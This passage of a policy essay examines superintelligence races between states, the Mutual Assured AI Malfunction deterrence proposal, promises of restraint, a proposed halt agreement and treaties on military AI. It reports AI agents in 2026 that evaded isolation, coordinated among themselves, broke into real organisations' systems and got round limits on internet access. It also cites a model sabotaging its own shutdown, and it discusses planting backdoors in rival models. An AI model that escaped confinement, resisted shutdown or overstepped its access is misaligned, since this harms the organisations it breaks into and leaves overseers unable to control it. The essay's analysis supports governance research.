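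Leaders also have rivals at home. Roussel and colleagues note that the United States holds a presidential election every four years, which can favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interests. A president might get credit for an early lead in AI and leave office before control failed.

A programme can also outlast the rivalry that started it. The United States pursued the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany was building one. Germany surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945, though the war with Japan gave the project another reason to continue. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Stafford and colleagues recount that his calculations turned out to be flawed, but that physicists on the project kept worrying until the test.

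## What rivals may do about a superintelligence project

A government that sees a rival building superintelligence can race, hold back or try to stop the rival. It has a reason to try to stop the rival whether or not it thinks the rival can control the system. A rival that controls the system might use it to invent new weapons, neutralise nuclear forces and dominate every other country. If the rival loses control, the system might harm everyone, including countries that took no part in the race.

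In the illustrative game, a state loses 60 if its rival wins and keeps control, and 200 if control fails. Better control in the rival's laboratory would therefore reduce the danger to everyone else, but even perfect control would leave a loss of 60 if the rival won. A government that considers domination as bad as extinction would see no improvement.

Fear of domination would probably move a rival government to act sooner than fear of lost control. Intelligence services already judge what a foreign power could do with a new weapon, and they can imagine an enemy using AI against them without a theory of how it might go wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers repeatedly connected the company's abilities with American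 state power. A government that acts on the fear of lost control also has to explain why its own laboratories are any safer.

Allies of a state building superintelligence may worry more about the system escaping control than about being attacked with it. Britain has little reason to expect an American attack, but an American system that escaped control could harm Britain as badly as it could harm China. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect even allies to be gravely concerned if a state let AI systems design their own successors.

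### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is supposed to work

The best-known plan for turning these fears into stability is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

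Suppose the United States starts a project that could give it superintelligence well before anyone else. Chinese spies detect it, and China warns that it will disable the project unless the work stops. If the work continues, China begins with covert sabotage that spoils training runs, then moves to open cyber attacks and finally to strikes on data centres or their power supply. The United States can threaten Chinese projects in the same way. Each side expects the other to sabotage or attack any bid for dominance before it succeeds, so neither attempts one.

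Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion", as one trigger for sabotage. It could make a small lead grow very quickly, with few people overseeing the work, so it would raise fears of both domination and loss of control.

The plan is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to come true. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he puts the chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down also at 60 per cent. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

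But the first two numbers alone imply a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage. In the remaining 17 per cent or so, China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These numbers are one analyst's guesses. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats the whole idea as an example of hype about military AI.

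### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default, but says the situation would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and had enough ability to sabotage them.

Hendrycks and Khoja think projects are visible enough to rivals today. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and most laboratories have poor security. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, had already warned that developers might spread the work over many sites or hide it. Even if a project stayed in the open, a rival might misjudge what its AI could do, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to run thousands of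 automated researchers.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, points out that even developers struggle to predict a new model's abilities, which can also improve after training. It also finds a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

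Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. They are right, but that doesn't make the plan work, because a state acting on poor intelligence could bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

The threshold for sabotage is just as hard to agree on. Suppose a company automates 40 per cent of its research and adds five percentage points a month. After a year it has automated everything, though no single month's increase looked like an emergency. Critics call this salami slicing. MIRI adds that waiting for full automation may be too late, because some researchers think superintelligence could follow before a rival had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently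 destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and this seems to deter rivals even though the level of destruction is unspecified.

That comparison is only partly convincing. An attack that blacks out a city is sudden and obviously hostile, whereas automating research is ordinary business for an AI company. The generals' threat also works against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, set out in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason for China not to launch a cyber attack on an American AI project.

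### Attribution and recovery

Nuclear deterrence requires a victim to know who attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could identify the source of an AI-enabled attack, since advanced AI could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't require attribution because it doesn't depend on retaliation, and sabotage ruins a training run no matter who carries it out.

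This answers the objection as it applies to physical damage. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. An anonymous attack is a poor warning, because the victim may blame criminals, a different country or a faulty cable. If China wants the United States to understand the warning, it has to give up some deniability and risk retaliation.

Developers' ability to recover from sabotage is a more serious problem for the plan. MIRI notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two series of war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed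 the work but did not stop it.

If a superintelligence project needs 24 months of uninterrupted work and sabotage wipes out three months of progress in every six, the project will take 48 months. If sabotage slows both countries equally, the leader stays ahead and the race lasts longer. The extra time could help researchers improve control, but the sabotage would give both governments a reason to work in secret.

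Delaney describes a kind of sabotage that would be harder to undo. China could plant a backdoor in an American model, or merely claim to have planted one. An older saved copy would be little help if nobody knew when the tampering had happened. Even if the claim was false, the United States might lose confidence that it controlled the model and be afraid to use it for sensitive military work. The threat would be weaker if the United States had better ways to detect backdoors, such as those IARPA has been testing.

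Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it. Even a state that expects sabotage to succeed nine times out of ten may therefore try, because it could still win. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would at least steer the state away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection. That would make MAIM useful, but it would achieve much less than preventing superintelligence.

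To deter a determined state, a rival would have to threaten more than the project itself, such as the state's wider economy or armed forces. MIRI warns that this would make uncontrolled escalation far more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the standoff would also become dangerously unstable if projects could resist cyber attacks and other sabotage, because only the threat of ballistic strikes would remain.

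States that want MAIM to work therefore have to leave their own projects vulnerable. Delaney suggests that they build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not use the strongest cyber security. This vulnerability conflicts with the control that armed forces want. A laboratory open to Chinese sabotage is also easier for criminals and other states to break into, and a government can't be sure whose instructions its AI will follow if outsiders can tamper with it.

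### What a promise of restraint would have to cost

The leading state could try to make sabotage unnecessary by convincing its rivals that it would not use superintelligence to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. By "restraint" they mean a country's decision not to threaten another's survival even when it could easily do so. The United States would still build the technology, so this differs from the mutual restraint in the trust dilemma, where both sides hold back from building it.

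In Patell and Guest's basic model, a promise of restraint binds an aggressive American government only if the government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain by dominating its rivals. Suppose the government would gain 100 from domination, lose 30 in a preventive war, and lose 20 in reputation if it broke its promise. It would make the promise, avoid the war and then break its word, finishing with 80.

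Spending money in advance on a gesture of goodwill doesn't solve this. A government with no wish to dominate would pay up to 30 for such a gesture to avoid the war. The aggressive government would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. The aggressive government might therefore be more willing to make an expensive gesture.

A more promising option is a deposit that the United States would forfeit only if it broke its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But if superintelligence made the United States rich, a loss that looks enormous today might be trivial, and the country might also be able to take the chips back by force.

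Patell and Guest discuss several other measures, and rivals could check some much more easily than others.

| Measure | What a rival could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A public policy against striking first | The wording | Whether a later president would follow it |
| More power for Congress over the use of force | The law | Covert operations that few members of Congress know about |
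| A rule that American AI must respect other states' sovereignty | The published rule | Whether models obey it, and whether secret models exist |
| Chips kept in another country | The number held there | The number held elsewhere |
| Weapons that work only in defence | Weapons open to inspection | Replacements without the restriction |

Even a public law could fail to cover an attack by AI-designed weapons because of how it is worded. A war powers bill introduced in 2014, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

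Some restrictions on weapons would be simpler than others. A missile that won't work inside a certain area only has to determine its location, while one that fires only in self-defence has to identify an attack. The owner and the owner's enemies would both have reasons to feed the second missile false information.

Attempts to reassure rivals could also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that rivals might read a revision of Directive 3000.09 as a sign that the United States had discovered a new AI capability. Trump has ordered a revision for other reasons, but China may still have to decide what it means.

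### When the machine obeys one government

A government's promise is harder to believe when an AI system obeys that government perfectly, because the government can break the promise without anyone else's agreement. A president who orders a conventional attack needs thousands of people to carry it out, and some may object, resign or warn the newspapers. A perfectly obedient AI would remove much of that resistance. It would also obey whoever won the next election, so foreign governments would have to trust leaders they had never met. Leaders may also become more aggressive once domination looks possible.

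The more easily a government can change an AI system's behaviour, the less a rival can learn about its future behaviour from seeing it behave peacefully today. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse requests, so a rival would have to check the model repeatedly.

Rivals would be most reassured by a system that refused to help attack other countries even when its own government ordered it to. The Pentagon, however, would see such a refusal as a failure of command authority. It rejected Anthropic over two contractual exceptions, and a majority of the D.C. Circuit later treated training a model to refuse as a form of manipulation. An AI that refused an American president's order to help attack China would be far harder for the Pentagon to accept than those exceptions.

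Building a lasting guarantee into the AI might also make it less safe. The AI would have to resist attempts to remove the guarantee and refuse to help build any successor without it. But developers need to be able to correct a system's goals when they find a mistake, and a guarantee that is hard enough to remove to convince China could also stop Americans from fixing a dangerous fault.

Patell and Guest think that restraint could still help because a rival would be uncertain about more than American intentions. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence could bring dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to crush China. Together these imply a 10 per cent chance of being crushed. Measures that halved the 40 per cent figure would cut the overall chance to 5 per cent, which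 might be low enough to keep China from starting a war. Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would bind the United States once it was dominant, but adds that conquering China might still not be worth it.

### A halt agreement and the case against it

The most direct alternative to trusting a superpower with superintelligence is to stop anyone from building it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a halt led by the United States and China. In its criticism of MAIM, MIRI also recommended earlier thresholds based on chips and data centres.

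Their agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so its developer could not repeat that run. People could keep using existing models.

To make cheating difficult, the agreement would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each chip did a quadrillion useful calculations a second, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways of checking what the chips were doing.

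The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such research cuts the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁴ calculations to train by using about 4 × 10²¹ five years later, too few to require monitoring. The ban on large training runs would gradually become useless unless the research stopped too. Governments would have to watch thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, using interviews, informants and intelligence work.

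Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would cheat on an AI arms control treaty. American courts would hold American companies to it, they write, but the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind in AI, so it would gain from slowing the United States down. Dodge and Hochberg consider AI unsuited to arms control because the same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could find.

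Instead, they want the United States and its allies to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, manufacturing equipment, cloud computing and expertise. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. The other parties knew about the violations but did too little, so better inspection would not have helped. The halt agreement has the same weakness. Its enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a violator's AI work by other means, which raises the same doubts about credibility and escalation as MAIM.

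Dodge and Hochberg cite chip smuggling and Chinese access to American cloud services as evidence that an agreement would be impossible to police, but their own policy of denying China chips has to stop the same leaks without Chinese cooperation. They argue more persuasively that it is hard to see what a chip is doing than that it is hard to count chips. Scher and colleagues rely first on counting chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones.

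The two proposals also make opposite assumptions about control. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to align superintelligence, so a country that wins the race may lose control of what it has built. They would consider lifting the halt only after researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, among other conditions. Dodge and Hochberg describe the experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown, and write that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own". According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage, and the two authors edited it. Dodge and Hochberg still want the United States to go faster, but they don't explain how it would control the result.

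Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for a halt, and that a halt would become harder to verify with delay, as chips spread and training became cheaper. Delay would also weaken Dodge and Hochberg's policy. They cite estimates that Western control over the key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they expect ten years only if governments enforce their controls properly.

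## Whether fear of losing control restrains rival states

Governments are far from agreeing to halt superintelligence, but since 2023 many have promised to keep people in control of military AI. If fear motivated these promises, some should have led governments to make concessions, such as cancelling a weapon or allowing an inspection. Governments had new reasons for fear in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from two American laboratories entered real organisations' computer systems without permission.

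### What states have promised

| Commitment | Who joined | Who stayed out or objected |
|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | The United States and China | Russia has made no matching promise |
| US-led political declaration on military AI, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including Britain, France and Israel | China, Russia and India |
| REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
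| REAIM summit, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | The parties to the convention, by consensus | The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a stronger proposal |

None of these commitments bans or limits a weapon by law, and none gives anyone the right to inspect one.

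Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was easy to make because the United States, Britain and France had already made it in 2022, and few leaders would want software that could start a nuclear war without their approval. Xi has a particular reason to agree, since the Chinese Communist Party cannot tolerate any use of force that it did not order.

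The Lima statement requires a human to make the decision but does not cover the information behind it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. A government could replace Petrov with an AI system that passes every warning straight to the president and still comply with the statement, because the president would make the decision. But he might have ten minutes and no other source of information, which is roughly the position of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

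Outsiders cannot check whether either country keeps its promise, because nuclear command systems are among their most secret. The American promise also has less official backing than it did in 2024, because the framework that made it a rule for federal agencies was rescinded in June 2026. Congress's defence act for 2025 still says that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

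The political declaration asks states to make sure they can detect unintended behaviour in military AI and switch off a system that misbehaves. The Pentagon had adopted the same principle three years earlier, so the United States was asking others to accept its own policy. A February 2023 draft also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the version states endorsed that November left this out.

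The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have lost support as their texts have become more detailed. Rivalry is only one possible reason. The United States signed summit texts twice under Biden and declined to sign under Trump. It also voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against one in 2025. The change of president explains these reversals at least as well as a change in the race with China.

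### The compromise in Geneva

The main UN forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the CCW's review conference in November 2026 to start negotiating a binding treaty. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

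The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, attributes the failure of the talks to Russian objections. After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the conference settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. A group of government experts has two years to write it and recommend its legal form.

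News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretting a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts' previous task was only to formulate elements of a possible instrument, but any state that objected in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

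The 163 states that backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations could write a treaty in another forum. Campaigners and sympathetic governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would leave the main competitors free to keep competing.

### Why principles are easier to sign than definitions

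A treaty banning every weapon that picks a target without a person's approval would rule out Patriot in automatic mode, the guns that defend warships against missiles, and Israel's Harpy, a drone that has been able to hunt radars by itself since the 1990s. The United States and Israel would have to give up weapons they rely on. Hardly any army wants a weapon that nobody can stop, so every state could sign a treaty banning only those, and almost nothing would change. China's proposed definition comes close to this narrower ban.

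Britain has also used a narrow definition. From 2011 its military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no machine could then do. This let ministers say that Britain had no autonomous weapons and no plans to get any. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of other countries.

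States also have legitimate reasons to resist limits on autonomous weapons. Some attacks come too fast for a crew to approve each shot. The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war already apply to these weapons, and that a broad ban might prohibit weapons that would spare civilians. Definitions of autonomy also become outdated, as Britain's did once language models began to follow loosely worded instructions.

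Distrust also makes restraint difficult. Reuters reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries stayed free. Inspections could ease this problem for missiles, but they do much less for autonomy. An inspector who counts drones cannot tell whether an operator or the software decides to attack, because two drones can look identical when only one of them waits for an operator's order, and a software update can make either behave like the other.

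In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had come to depend on them. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and gave up one narrow use that few of them wanted. Autonomy is already part of many weapons in service, so a meaningful ban would require armies to give up far more.

The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. Almost every defence ministry would say it doesn't want unpredictable weapons. But enforcing a ban on them would require an agreed test of predictability, and even the Pentagon has no general standard for how predictable a weapon must be. Better ways of measuring control would therefore help people writing treaties as well as armies that want to deploy the weapons.

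### The break-ins of 2026 and the laboratories' pauses

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was larger than it first appeared. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. The Associated Press also reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

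These incidents are a fair test of whether visible loss of control produces restraint, even though nobody died and none of the agents belonged to an army. The agents acted outside their limits, their developers did not stop them promptly, and governments heard about it.

The laboratories showed some restraint. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and would resume training only with better safeguards.

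These pauses were short compared with the American lead over China, which David Sacks had put at six to nine months. If every American laboratory had stopped work for two weeks, the country would have lost between 5 and 8 per cent of that lead. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run.

OpenAI's decision about Astra's successor was more expensive. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Cases like this, in which a developer holds back a product for lack of control, are hard to find in the military record.

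OpenAI may have had motives besides fear of losing control for shelving the model. Customers won't pay for an agent that attacks other companies, and OpenAI had good reason to look careful while facing a Senate inquiry over the Hugging Face break-in. But shelving a major model is an expensive way to improve an image, so safety was probably part of the reason.

The laboratories also began making conditional promises to one another. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to pace its progress, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. Each company was more willing to accept a limit if the other did, as companies in a trust dilemma would be. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security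 concerns.

### No brakes in Washington

President Trump drew a different conclusion from the same events. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is what the racing argument predicts. But he also dislikes regulation in general, so he might well have refused guardrails even if China had no AI industry. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in November he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

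Three days after the remark about brakes, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It concerns how the companies govern themselves, so it does not limit what the Pentagon may do with their models.

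The break-ins very probably helped bring about the accord, which also suited both sides politically. Trump could show that he had acted without accepting a law, and the companies could show Congress that they were already under supervision. Some of the companies had been willing to go further. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, perhaps because it had to be careful and wanted the same to be required of its competitors.

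### A dialogue with China

The United States and China responded to AI risks with talks. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi visited Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments then announced a direct channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of all kinds, including systems far short of superintelligence.

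US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent explained the plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other to serious incidents. The two countries could share test methods without revealing their models, and this could help each estimate how far it can control its own.

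The alert channel will be useful only if governments use it even when doing so is embarrassing. If an agent escaped from a PLA laboratory and China reported it, the United States would learn that the laboratory had agents capable of escaping. Neither side has published a definition of a serious incident. Older channels have failed at such moments. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

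Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, may have served as the exchange due by November. The two governments are not known to have held a separate session. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. In the Chinese account, which appears in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to make sure AI always remains under human control.

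Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

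Bessent's two versions differ greatly in scope. If a person must be involved in "any" military decision, a drone that picks its own targets may break the agreement every time it attacks. A commander bound only on "major" operations could order an offensive and let machines choose every target in it. The word "involved" is just as loose, since Patriot would have met that requirement in 2003, when people were supervising the system as it fired on Lieutenant White. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

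Still, the understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also the first sign that Trump would say something similar to Xi about military AI. If both governments put it in writing and listed the decisions that machines may not make, it could become a real constraint.

Russia was also in Shenzhen. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration on 19 November repeating that nuclear war must never be fought. This was an obvious chance to bring Russia into the Lima promise, but AI is not among the agreed points listed in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration anyway, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

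Trade explains much of the friendliness in Shenzhen. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks China badly needs to stop such controls from multiplying. Xi gives up little by agreeing with Trump about human control, and doing so may help him prevent further controls. Economic officials are also in charge of the dialogue. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent set it up with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade talks. Defence officials would have to join before the dialogue could settle anything about weapons.

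Bessent said the competition would continue, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyber attacks. His argument treats fear of what AI might do as a reason to develop it faster.

### The Pentagon since October

On 30 September, five days after the two governments announced the incident channel, Hegseth said he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. A memo of 30 November set its first deadlines. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin limited operations by 1 October (Vincent, 2026). According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law.

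The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. The milestones Vincent reports cover leadership, careers and legal powers, but not testing the weapons or stopping them. A single headquarters could in principle improve control, for example by requiring every drone to respond to the same recall signal. But the Pentagon published its plans for more autonomy within days of the laboratories' most serious pause, and it kept to those plans after Shenzhen.

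Other programmes kept growing too. In May, the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the Pentagon is now looking for AI tools to track missile and space threats.

The Pentagon did tighten its control over what language models say. New contract guidance in October gave suppliers 15 working days to respond when the department notifies them that a model's answers seem to breach its standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Purchasing officers may also ask about a model's testing and safeguards, which could help them spot a badly controlled system. But the guidance implements an order Trump signed in 2025 against "woke" AI and mainly covers what models tell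 their users, so an agent that broke into a company's computers would still meet both standards if its answers were truthful and neutral.

In October, the GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the duties of the office that oversees responsible AI and end the office's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but it had made neither change by 22 October, as the GAO confirmed to NPR in KJZZ's story. That was only eight days after the report came out, too soon to expect much.

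### Did the break-ins slow military programmes?

There is no public sign that the Hugging Face break-in slowed military adoption. The Pentagon put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil on 31 August, five days after OpenAI and METR published their reports on the break-in. It had excluded Anthropic over two contract clauses, yet it went ahead with OpenAI, whose agents had just attacked another company. This is further evidence that the Pentagon cares more about command authority than about governability. However, a chatbot that drafts unclassified documents is much easier to contain than hundreds of agents in a hacking test, and the approval had probably been under way for months.

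An incident can alarm an army without changing its plans. It changes the decision to deploy a system only if it pushes the estimated chance that the system will work as intended below the required threshold. In the deployment rule's invented numbers, the Pentagon required 50 per cent with a rival catching up and 90 per cent without one. If the break-ins lowered its estimate for a targeting system from 80 to 60 per cent, it would still deploy the system with a rival catching up. Without a rival, it would already have been waiting, because 80 per cent was below the threshold.

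Officials could also reasonably doubt that the incidents had much to do with their weapons. An agent built to break into computer networks can surprise its owner in many more ways than a drone that flies to a set of coordinates. METR's findings showed that agents are hard to contain, but also that they can break into a well-known technology company, and some intelligence services would want that ability.

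Some restraint in China or the United States may not be visible yet. If a programme lost its funding because of the incidents, for example, the cut might not appear until the next budget.

The break-ins probably helped bring about the talks, since an incident channel was an obvious response to them. But American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and the trade truce gave both presidents a reason to announce something friendly. The Harris brothers' prediction about a deadly AI disaster remains untested, because the shock and the agreements of 2026 were much smaller.

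The case for control research became stronger, but government spending on it is not known to have increased in response. AI Forge's second round of research problems came from a plan that the White House published a year before the break-ins. Companies had a more direct incentive. DARPA thought industry neglected several problems, including how to confine agents, but after a summer in which poor confinement delayed training and lost OpenAI a product launch, companies have a financial reason to work on that problem at least.
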